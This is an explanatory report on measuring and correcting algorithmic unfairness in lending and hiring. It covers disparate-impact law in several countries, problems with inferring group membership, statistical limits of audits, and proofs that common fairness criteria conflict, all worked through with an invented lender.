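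The Justice Department made the legal case for the retreat in its June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, argues that employers who fear liability for a statistical gap will hire by race to avoid the gap. The office would treat a disparity mainly as a way to detect intentional discrimination, and would presume that a practice is job related unless it is irrational or arbitrary.

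De Kervor and Levine, who oppose the policy, reply that no such opinion can repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, and that private plaintiffs and states can still sue. They are right under current law. But they expect the question to reach the Supreme Court soon, and the Court could side with the government.

A lender's position is less clear than an employer's. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks Title VII's wording about effects, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Act, removed the "effects test" from them with effect from 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig warns in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may disagree with the bureau. A coalition is already challenging the rule, arguing in the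 National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) that it contradicts fifty years of consistent practice by Congress, regulators and judges. In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld a disparate-impact verdict against a mortgage lender that was based partly on the Act.

State law is a further risk. Steptoe cites New Jersey's new rules on disparate impact and a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender. The settlement arose partly from AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The invented lender's ratio of 0.68 might not interest a federal regulator today, but it could still lead to a private lawsuit or a state investigation.

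### What American law allows a designer to do

In the United States, mortgage lenders generally have to ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex. For most other consumer credit, federal rules forbid lenders from asking, except when they are testing their own compliance. Now that those rules no longer treat unequal effects as discrimination, a lender may find it harder to argue that a bias test counts as a compliance test. Employers, by contrast, routinely keep records of these traits for the EEOC.

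The 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers to adjust employment test scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate hiring thresholds for these groups are therefore illegal, even if they would equalise error rates. With narrow exceptions, lenders may not consider race or sex in credit decisions either. One exception was for special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that for-profit lenders can no longer use certain protected traits to define who qualifies.

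Corrections now also carry a risk of federal enforcement. In April 2026, IBM agreed to pay $17.1 million to settle federal allegations involving demographic hiring goals. The case relied on a law against defrauding the government, and de Kervor and Levine note that this legal theory is untested.

Designers have more freedom before anyone has applied. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. By analogy, comparing several models before launch and choosing an accurate one with a small gap between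 groups is safer than changing the scores of people who have already applied.

US Justice Department guidance from July 2025 treats neutral criteria as possible "unlawful proxies" if they stand in for a protected characteristic. A designer who adds a feature to the model only because it raises group B's approvals could be accused of using such a proxy.

Some local rules require bias to be measured but not corrected. New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish the selection rates and the ratios between them by sex, by race or ethnic group, and by the two combined. The city sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.68 can stay in use.

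Colorado's 2024 AI Act contained a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but on 14 May 2026, before the act took effect, the governor signed a replacement. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new law drops this duty. It instead requires transparency and documentation where an automated tool materially influences an important decision. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). People who get an adverse decision can have wrong data corrected and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider. The campaign group EPIC points out that they can't sue under the law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

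### The United Kingdom

The UK's Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination in terms close to the EU's, but its ban on discrimination in services also covers characteristics such as religion and disability. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants had passed a promotion test less often than others, for unknown reasons. The Supreme Court held that claimants must show that a practice puts their group at a disadvantage, but need not show why. This makes it easier to challenge a model that its developers cannot fully explain. Global Witness has asked British regulators to investigate Facebook's job adverts under the Act.

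Public bodies have an additional duty to consider equality in advance. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached it by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The Data Protection Act 2018 has a provision for equality monitoring, which covers data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but does not extend to decisions about a particular person. A British lender could therefore use ethnicity to measure its approval gap, but would need some other legal ground for a threshold that depended on each applicant's ethnicity. The Equality Act permits proportionate positive action for disadvantaged groups, but the lender would have to persuade a court that a lower threshold was proportionate, which would be difficult if many of the extra borrowers defaulted.

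### Brazil and India

Brazilian law makes it easier to justify correcting racial disparities than to measure them. Since 2022 the Inter-American Convention against Racism has had the rank of a constitutional amendment. It defines indirect racial discrimination much as EU law does, and it exempts affirmative action that ends once it has achieved its purpose. But Brazil's law on credit histories bars databases from including social and ethnic origin, health, sexual orientation and religious belief. The general data-protection law allows companies to use sensitive data only with specific consent or on a short list of other grounds. A lender could therefore have good legal arguments for closing a racial gap but lack the records needed to detect it.

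India has no general statute against discrimination by private companies, and the constitution's equality guarantees mainly bind the state. The Supreme Court recognised indirect discrimination in *Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021), a case women army officers brought against the government. The Reserve Bank's fair-practices code bans lenders from discriminating by sex, caste or religion, but lets banks take part in credit schemes for "weaker sections" of society. India's 2023 data-protection act has no special category for sensitive data, so data about caste gets no more protection than a phone number. This makes it easier to audit by caste lawfully, but leaves people more exposed if the lender misuses or loses the data.

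### One correction in several countries

Suppose groups A and B are ethnic groups, and the lender wants one worldwide policy to narrow the gap between 56% and 38%. The table compares four measures it might adopt.

| Measure | Where the law requires or supports it | Where it is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every applicant for their ethnicity | US mortgages, where lenders generally have to ask | Most other US consumer loans; the EU, unless strictly necessary |
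| Send each applicant's ethnicity to one global audit team | Nowhere | The EU, if the team belongs to another company |
| Replace the model with an equally accurate one that has a smaller gap | The EU and UK, where the old model would be hard to justify | The US, if the lender picks features as stand-ins for race |
| Lower the threshold for group B | Nowhere required; Brazil's exemption for affirmative action gives some support | The US, where lenders may not consider race; the EU and UK, where it may be direct discrimination |

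## Measuring disparities when group data are missing, scarce or unreliable

Even where the law lets a lender ask applicants their ethnicity, many won't answer. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in its voluntary survey, and that these members differ systematically from the rest. If applicants from group B who expect to be refused a loan tend to leave the question blank, the lender will underestimate its approval gap.

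### Finding out who belongs to which group

Companies often want to measure racial gaps without letting the team that runs the model see anyone's race. Airbnb brought in an outside organisation to help it measure gaps in how often hosts accept guests. LinkedIn does the work in-house, where one team holds the race data, another holds the model's scores and outcomes, and the two exchange encrypted tables that reveal only group totals. An in-house approach might suit an EU lender, which is not allowed to pass such data to another company. However, Osoba and colleagues found that testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing an ordinary system.

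With so few survey answers, LinkedIn mostly infers race by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method starts from US census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname, then adjusts for where the person lives:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{name, place}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{name}) \times P(\text{place} \mid \text{race}).$$

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain neighbourhood. Then someone with that surname who lives there has a 75% probability of being Black. This calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each race.

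### How wrong labels change the gap

Suppose the invented lender infers its applicants' groups, and 75% of the people it labels A really belong to A, and likewise for B. If the mistakes have nothing to do with who gets a loan, the approval rates it measures are

$$\text{labelled A: } 0.75 \times 56\% + 0.25 \times 38\% = 51.5\%$$
$$\text{labelled B: } 0.75 \times 38\% + 0.25 \times 56\% = 42.5\%.$$

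The gap has halved from 18 points to 9, and the ratio has risen from 0.68 to 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule.

LinkedIn counts each person towards every group in proportion to the probabilities, rather than assigning them to one. In the lending example this makes the error worse, because counting each applicant 75% towards one group and 25% towards the other mixes the groups a second time and reduces the measured gap to 4.5 points.

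The same can happen with real data. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) examined 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters was 52.9 points. Assigning each voter a single inferred race understated the gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool, and weighting voters by the probability of each race understated it by 58% to 81%. LinkedIn found no statistically significant racial bias in two of its ranking systems, but it used probability weighting, which could have shrunk a real gap too far for the test to detect.

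Weighting isn't always less accurate than using labels. *STRATA* (2025) compares methods on 108,560 US pandemic loans, where the true racial gap in loan forgiveness was 0.143 percentage points. Weighting gave an estimate of 0.149, while two sets of labels gave 0.186 and 0.080. This is weak evidence for any method, because the gap was very small and the uncertainty was large.

A lender that knows how often its labels are right can correct for the dilution. In the example, it would divide the 9-point gap by 0.5 (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) and recover the true 18. Pipal and colleagues had most success with BIRDiE, which estimates race and outcome together, so that a person's party also helps to indicate their race. Its main versions came within 3 points of the true gap. The method assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, names are unrelated to the outcome. That may be false in lending,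 since a surname can also indicate class.

Missing labels cause a different error. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half the voters, and 89% of those labels were correct. It was especially likely to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters. As a result, its labels overstated the age gap between white and Black voters by 6 years, when the true gap was 4.3 years. Correcting for the tool's average error rate in each race would not fix this, because the unlabelled voters differed from others of the same race.

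### Why these methods travel badly

BISG depends on census tables of surnames and on a single official set of racial categories. Osoba and colleagues doubt that it can work in the EU, where both the relevant groups and the ways governments collect data differ between member states. Tools that learn from names directly have a similar problem. Pipal and colleagues tested one trained on US voter files. It correctly classified about 74% of the North Carolina voters but only about 62% of the authors cited in political science journals, who come from many countries.

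A method's accuracy can vary even within one country. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash sorted people into India's four official caste categories with 75.3% accuracy in Bihar and 57.7% in Rajasthan. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) explains that surnames in Bihar often indicate a person's caste, whereas the Rajasthani names often didn't. Sometimes a name lacks the information a tool needs. Pipal and colleagues tested tools that infer gender on 10,000 Chinese given names written in Latin letters, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. Men and women share so many of these names that even the best possible tool would have been right about only 80% of the people who have them.

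The lender can't reuse error rates from another country either. If the true gap in a new market were 18 points but only 60% of the lender's labels were right, it would measure a gap of 3.6 points. Dividing by 0.5, the correction factor from the old market, would give an estimate of only 7.2 points. Before relying on inferred groups in any market, the lender should therefore ask a random sample of local applicants to state their group, where the law allows, and check the inferred labels against their answers.

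### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the lender tests its model on 200 people from group B whose group and outcome it knows for certain. At a base rate of 30%, only 60 of them would repay, and the true positive rate depends on those 60 alone. If the model approves 48 of them, the rate is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{60}} \approx 0.10.$$

The confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, therefore runs from about 70% to 90%. The margin shrinks slowly as the test grows:

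| Test cases from group B | Would repay | Margin on a true positive rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | about 20 points |
| 200 | 60 | 10 points |
| 820 | 246 | 5 points |
| 2,280 | 684 | 3 points |

The gap between two groups' rates is less certain than either rate, because both rates contain error. In a test with 200 cases from each group, 120 people in A and 60 in B would repay. If the model approved exactly 80% of those who would repay in each group, the true gap could still plausibly be as large as 12 points in either direction. In a small country, a year's applications from group B might not be enough to narrow that range. The lender can wait longer or include more of group B in the test, but cases from other countries won't establish how the model performs in this one.

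Groups defined by more than one attribute, such as women in group B, are smaller still. In the earlier example, the model approved 90% of creditworthy men in group B but only 70% of creditworthy women. In a test with 30 of each, it would approve 27 men and 21 women. This 20-point gap would be barely statistically significant under one common test and fall just short under another.

A group can be too small for any result to show a statistically significant disadvantage. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate that if a system refuses 90% of people overall, a group in which everyone is refused needs at least 35 members before the difference is statistically significant. They use standard confidence intervals for large groups and a simulation-based method for small ones. The simulation gives more reliable intervals but doesn't add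 data, so a non-significant result for a small group doesn't mean that the model treats it fairly.

Small groups can also make an effective correction appear not to work. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested one correction on 14 combinations of model and dataset with large gaps between groups, and in five it seemed not to help. All five results reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on data held back from training. But a minimum group size excludes the smallest groups from the test.

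Testing many groups creates false alarms. If a lender tests 100 groups that its model treats fairly, about five will show a "significant" gap at the usual 95% level. Statistical corrections reduce these false alarms, but they also make real gaps harder to detect.

### Setting tolerances before seeing the results

The lender should write down its criterion, groups and tolerance before it runs the test. Suppose it will tolerate a gap of 5 points in true positive rates. The model passes if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within 5 points of zero, and fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. Any other result is inconclusive. With 200 cases per group, the model can't pass, because the interval is too wide even when the measured rates are equal. Passing would take about 1,230 cases per group. Setting a looser tolerance in small countries would give the weakest protection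 to the people the lender knows least about.

A threshold for unfairness that works in one place may not suit another. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) shows this with simulated cities, using a measure that compares people with similar qualifications who live in different areas. Even a fair system produces some disparity on this measure, partly because of where people happen to live. A threshold taken from another population wrongly flagged up to 21% of fair systems as unfair.

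One solution is to decide in advance which people are comparable and how much regional variation is legitimate, for example because local job markets differ. The auditor then simulates fair systems in the same population and flags the real system only if its disparity would be unusual among them. This reduced false alarms to between 3.4% and 6.2%, close to the intended 5%. However, the audit detected only 22.4% of unfair systems, so passing it is weak evidence of fairness.

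### When outcomes are missing or biased

In group B, a real lender would see 240 borrowers repay and 140 default, which gives the positive predictive value of 63.2%. It would not know how many of the 620 people it declined would have repaid. If all of them would have, the true positive rate would be 28%, and if none would have, it would be 100%. So the lender can check predictive parity, but not equal opportunity, from its own records.

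To fill the gap, the lender could approve a random 100 of those 620 applicants. About ten would repay, and the lender could estimate that the true positive rate lies between 71% and 91%. But about 90 would default, which would harm them as well as the lender, so the experiment should use small loans. The lender could instead check whether declined applicants repaid loans from other companies, but that works only where credit records are good, and those loans may have had different terms.

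Sometimes outcomes are missing even for the people a system selects. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, could compare how often the agency shortlisted men and women, but not what happened after shortlisting, because employers sent back no data.

Where outcome data do exist, they may record past discrimination. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) studied this with data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of younger applicants and 14% of older ones. Because the résumés differed in age but were otherwise comparable, Sariola and colleagues could treat the difference as bias in the employers' decisions.

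They applied a common correction to the training data, deleting older applicants without callbacks until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then trained models to imitate the employers' decisions and compared the age groups' false positive rates, using those decisions as the labels. On this test, one type of model, a random forest, now seemed to favour older applicants by 3.1 points.

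The researchers next repaired the test labels. They estimated how much each callback had depended on age, then reversed the decisions where age seemed to matter most until the callback rates were equal. Judged by the repaired labels, the same random forest favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points and a neural network by 9.5, which the paper reports as a hidden gap of about 10%.

Also training the random forest on repaired labels reduced its gap to 1.7 points. That result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Sariola and colleagues repaired the training and test labels with the same procedure. They also could not know which applicants would have done the job well. A lender could run a similar experiment to find bias in its loan officers' decisions, but invented applicants never repay or default, so the experiment would not correct its repayment records.

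### What an audit can miss

Even with good data, an auditor can miss a gap by combining decisions that should be analyzed separately. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It covers nearly 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by one company, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to recommend them or not.

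Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of individual positions (17.6% without correcting for the number of tests) had both a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

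| Type of job | Ratio for Black applicants, positions combined | Positions that fail for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 14.7% |
| Business and financial | 0.83 | 13.9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 16.7% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 25.0% (2 of 8) |
| Sales | 0.94 | 3.1% |

Pooling positions by type of job still hid most of the failures. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains how this can happen. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two rates can cancel out when combined. High approval rates in one country could likewise hide low ones in another.

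Race was unknown for about 60% of the study's applicants, and the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 people had stated their race. They expect that they undercounted the problem. The racial categories were also American, although many applicants lived in India, Britain and elsewhere. The study didn't test whether the games predicted performance at work, so it can't show which gaps in recommendations an employer could justify in court.

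An audit of one employer would also miss people whom the same vendor's models reject everywhere they apply. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to large US companies. If banks in several countries buy the same credit model, migrants could similarly be refused credit in both their old country and their new one.

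A system can also pass a fairness audit because it doesn't work. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that a résumé screener may appear unbiased only because it can't assess any candidate properly. An audit should therefore report accuracy next to every fairness measure.

### Test sets from many countries

Some systems can be tested on public data before launch. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the best recent example, a dataset called FHIBE that was created at Sony to test systems that analyse images of people. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants consented to this use, described their own ancestry and pronouns, and can withdraw their images at any time. A lender could use FHIBE to test software that checks applicants' identities from selfies, but not to test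 its loan model, because the dataset contains no financial records.

A dataset can cover many groups and still have too few people in some of them. About 45% of the images in Sony's dataset come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania, but only 4% each come from Europe and from Latin America and the Caribbean. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images per group. Adding more images would be expensive. Sony paid about \$308,500 to collect 28,703 images, from which it chose the final set, and about \$450,000 more for quality checks, legal work and a data platform.

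Two test sets can also give conflicting results. Software for detecting people in images was more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but for lighter skin on FACET, an older set. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the discrepancy to differences in pose and in how much of the body was visible. For one model, accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone among images that showed most of the body. A company that used only one set might have tried to correct for skin tone when the software actually had trouble detecting partly hidden bodies.

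## Why the fairness criteria cannot all be met

In 2016 ProPublica and Northpointe both had correct figures on COMPAS but reached opposite conclusions because they tested different criteria. ProPublica in effect tested equalised odds. It found that false alarms were more common among Black defendants, and that Black defendants who reoffended were about half as likely as white ones to have a low-risk label. Northpointe tested predictive parity and found that high-risk labels were equally reliable for both races.

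Some critics blamed ProPublica's cut-off for the racial gap in error rates. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted every score above 4 as high-risk, while the critics preferred a cut-off of 7. Chouldechova tested the whole range and found that error rates differed by race at every cut-off, while predictive values were roughly equal from 4 up. She then proved that no cut-off could have equalized both the error rates and the predictive values, because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended.

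Her proof rests on one equation. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. The number of true positives is $pN \times \text{TPR}$. For every true positive there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false ones (with a PPV of 80%, for example, one false positive for every four true ones). Dividing the number of false positives by the $(1-p)N$ people for whom the outcome is false gives

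$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}.$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, only $p/(1-p)$ can differ on the right side of the equation, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates. In the COMPAS data, $p/(1-p)$ is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal PPV and TPR, the false positive rate would therefore have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap further.

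Suppose the invented lender wants group B to have the same PPV as group A (85.7%) and the same TPR (80%). The equation then gives

$$\text{FPR}_B = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.143}{0.857} \times 0.8 = 5.7\%,$$

against 20% in group A. The lender would still approve the 240 people in group B who would repay, but only 40 of those who would not, instead of 140. It would need a much better model for group B, and people in group A who would default would then be over three times as likely to get a loan as their counterparts in B. It could also match the groups by levelling down. To bring group A's PPV down to B's 63.2% with the same TPR, it would have to approve 280 of the 400 bad risks in group A instead of 80.

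The rule has exceptions, but they are of little use. A lender that approves only people who are certain to repay has no false positives in any group, and it can approve the same share of good risks in each. A lender that approves no good risks can also meet the criteria.

### The theorem for scores

The lender might hope to avoid the conflict by looking at the scores themselves rather than at yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this does not work either. They asked a score to meet three conditions:

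- it is calibrated within each group;
- people who would repay have the same average score in both groups;
- people who would not repay have the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions are a version of equalised odds for scores. In the proof, $y$ is the average score of people who would repay and $x$ is the average score of people who would not.

Because a calibrated score matches the repayment rate at every level, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who would repay, and the group's average score equals its base rate. Splitting that average by outcome gives

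$$(1-p)x + py = p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

For the lender's two groups, this becomes

$$\text{A: } x = 1.5\,(1-y) \qquad\qquad \text{B: } x = 0.43\,(1-y).$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only when $y = 1$ and $x = 0$. Prediction must then be perfect, with a score of 100% for everyone who would repay and 0% for everyone else. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and even giving everyone the base rate as their score would meet all three conditions.

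With any other calibrated score, the average scores of people with the same outcome differ between groups. For example, if people who would default score 15% on average in both groups, those who would repay must average 90% in group A and 65% in group B. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) graphs this result as $x$ against $1-y$. Each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the base rate, and the two lines meet only at perfect prediction.

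The proof does not depend on where the scores come from. It applies to a loan officer's estimates as much as to a model's, whether or not the model uses the group label.

Weakening calibration does not help much. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, replace it with the requirement that average scores differ between groups by exactly as much as base rates do. A score that overstated everyone's chance of repaying by 10 points would fail calibration but pass this test. A group's average score minus its base rate is

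$$x - p\,(x + 1 - y),$$

so if $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, this quantity can be equal only if the base rates are equal or $x + 1 - y = 0$, which again means perfect prediction. Stewart and colleagues prove the same result for ratios instead of differences.

### Why each pair conflicts

The theorem covers calibration and equalised odds. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a single proof for all three pairings of demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration. The table shows the conditions a score must meet to satisfy each pair when base rates differ.

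| Pair | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Equalised odds and calibration | Perfect prediction |
| Demographic parity and equalised odds | A score unrelated to the outcome |
| Demographic parity and calibration | Nothing will do it |

As the proof above shows, demographic parity and calibration cannot both hold for groups A and B. A calibrated score averages 60% in group A and 30% in group B however good the model is, but demographic parity requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores.

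For demographic parity and equalised odds, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give a short proof for yes-or-no decisions. A group's selection rate is $p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap in selection rates is

$$(p_A - p_B)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}),$$

which for the lender is $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, the familiar gap between 56% and 38%. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case good and bad risks have the same chance of approval, so the lender might as well draw lots.

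Bargh and colleagues illustrate this conflict with a bank that picks out promising mortgage applications for closer study. Among experienced workers, 33% are good risks, meaning they repay on time, compared with 10% of young workers. If the bank picks 30% of each group and wants equal error rates, it has to pick 30% of the good risks and 30% of the bad ones. If it still picks 30% of each group but finds 70% of the good risks in both, it wrongly picks 10% of the bad risks among experienced workers and 26% among young ones. This matters in the Netherlands because the human rights institute's guidance on profiling calls for comparing each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues show that this comparison is the same as demographic parity and argue that auditors should check base rates before relying on it.

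By the same reasoning, no lender that approves anyone can satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. To meet the first two, it must approve people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate. The share of approved people who repay then equals the group's base rate, 60% in one group and 30% in the other, which violates predictive parity.

Demographic parity and predictive parity can both hold for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the lender approves 280 people in each group, of whom 240 would repay. The approval rate is 28% and the PPV 85.7% in both groups. But the lender has refused 60% of the people in group A who would have repaid, and 20% of those in group B. Half of the people it declined in group A would have repaid, compared with 8% in group B. Predictive parity covers only the people the lender approved, whereas calibration covers everyone,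 so predictive parity misses this difference.

The conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds is also a matter of degree. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \;\le\; \frac{\text{gap in selection rates} + \text{larger gap in error rates}}{\text{gap in base rates}},$$

where the left side measures how well the decisions separate good risks from bad. The lender is exactly at this limit, since $0.18/0.3 = 0.6$. If it wanted to cut the gap in approvals to 6 points and keep its error rates equal, TPR − FPR could be no more than 0.2. It could get there by deciding two-thirds of its applications by tossing a coin, which would leave it approving 60% of good risks and 40% of bad ones.

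### How large the failures must be

The theorems for scores show that some criterion must fail, but not by how much. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, January 2026) gives an equation for the total amount by which the criteria fail. The equation applies to any score that is calibrated over the whole population, even if it is not calibrated within each group.

The equation combines two kinds of unfairness. Imbalance, $b_y$, is group A's average score minus group B's among people with the same outcome ($b_1$ for those who would repay and $b_0$ for those who would not). Miscalibration, $c_s$, is group A's repayment rate minus group B's among people with the same score $s$. Then

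$$\underbrace{w_1 b_1 + w_0 b_0}_{\text{imbalance}} + \underbrace{\sum_s v_s c_s}_{\text{miscalibration}} = \text{MSE} \times \big[P(A \mid Y=1) - P(A \mid Y=0)\big].$$

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default). The bracket is the difference between group A's share of the people who would repay and its share of those who would not. Each weight is the share of the population with that outcome or score, multiplied by both group A's and group B's shares of those people. A gap therefore counts more where there are many people and both groups are well represented. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

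The lender has 900 applicants who would repay, 600 of them in group A, and 1,100 who would not, 400 of them in group A. The gap in group share is

$$\frac{600}{900} - \frac{400}{1100} = 0.303,$$

and the weights on imbalance are

$$w_1 = 0.45 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.100, \qquad w_0 = 0.55 \times \tfrac{4}{11} \times \tfrac{7}{11} = 0.127.$$

Suppose the lender's score has an error of 0.15 and is calibrated within groups, so that miscalibration is zero. If the imbalance is the same for both outcomes, it must be

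$$b = \frac{0.15 \times 0.303}{0.100 + 0.127} = 0.20.$$

Group B therefore scores 0.20 lower on average than group A among people with the same outcome. People who would repay have an average score of 73% in group A and 53% in group B, while those who would not repay average 40% in group A and 20% in group B. Cutting the error to 0.10 reduces the difference to 0.13. If a lender knew only which group each applicant belonged to and used that group's base rate as the score, the error would be 0.225 and the difference would be 0.30.

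The lender could instead make the two groups' average scores match among people who repay and among people who default. All of the unavoidable disparity would then be miscalibration, and people in group A would tend to repay more often than people in group B with the same score.

The proof splits covariances, which measure how far two quantities vary together. Let $G$ be 1 for people in group A and 0 for people in group B, let $\Delta$ be the 0.303 gap, and write $B$ and $C$ for the imbalance and miscalibration terms. Some of the covariance between repayment and group remains among people with the same score, and that part is $C$. Because the score is calibrated overall, the rest equals the covariance between score and group, so

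$$\text{Cov}(Y,G) = C + \text{Cov}(S,G).$$

Splitting the covariance between score and group by outcome in the same way gives

$$\text{Cov}(S,G) = B + \Delta\,\text{Cov}(S,Y).$$

$\text{Cov}(Y,G)$ also equals $\Delta\,\text{Var}(Y)$, so $B + C = \Delta\,[\text{Var}(Y) - \text{Cov}(S,Y)]$. For a calibrated score, the bracketed expression is the mean squared error.

The equation also covers yes-or-no decisions if the lender treats each decision as a score equal to the repayment rate of everyone who received it. The lender's original model has equal error rates for both groups, so it has no imbalance, and predictive gaps make up the equation's entire total. Among the people the model approves, 86% in group A and 63% in group B would repay. Among those it declines, the rates are 27% in group A and 10% in group B.

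A correction that leaves the error unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, while a correction that increases the error also increases total unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin tested this on the COMPAS data. Giving a model more features reduced both its error and its total unfairness. Standard fairness corrections tended to reduce one kind of unfairness, increase another and raise the total.

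However, the total is a net figure, so a small total does not guarantee small gaps. If a score favours group A among people who would repay and group B among people who would not, the two gaps can cancel out. The equation also fails if the score is not calibrated overall, as can happen when a company takes a model to a country with different base rates.

When base rates are fixed, the only way to reduce the conflict between the fairness criteria is to predict better, and *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that this has limits too. If outcomes for one group are inherently uncertain, even the best possible rule makes errors about that group, and the lender can equalise errors across groups only by accepting a worse overall result. Even if a perfect rule exists, no learning method is guaranteed to find a fair approximation to it from a finite sample in every case, though this is a worst-case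 result and a particular lender may do better. A model that is too simple to describe one group will also stay inaccurate for that group, however much data the lender collects.

### Why passing a checklist does not prove fairness

In May 2026 Matsui Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of fairness criteria that do not conflict can certify that a model is fair, even if the model meets all of them.

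In the theorem, a fairness criterion compares two groups on the average of some quantity, such as the share of people the model approves. If the groups' data differ in some way, meeting every criterion on a finite list always leaves some other criterion unmet.

The proof treats the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction. The groups satisfy a criterion when the arrow is at right angles to its direction. If the arrow is at right angles to every direction on the list, the designer can take the arrow's direction as a new criterion, and the groups will fail it. For example, a lender might match approval rates at a threshold of 50% and find that they differ at 60%. If it matches them there too, they may still differ at 55%. Unlike the earlier theorems, this theorem holds even when base rates are equal.

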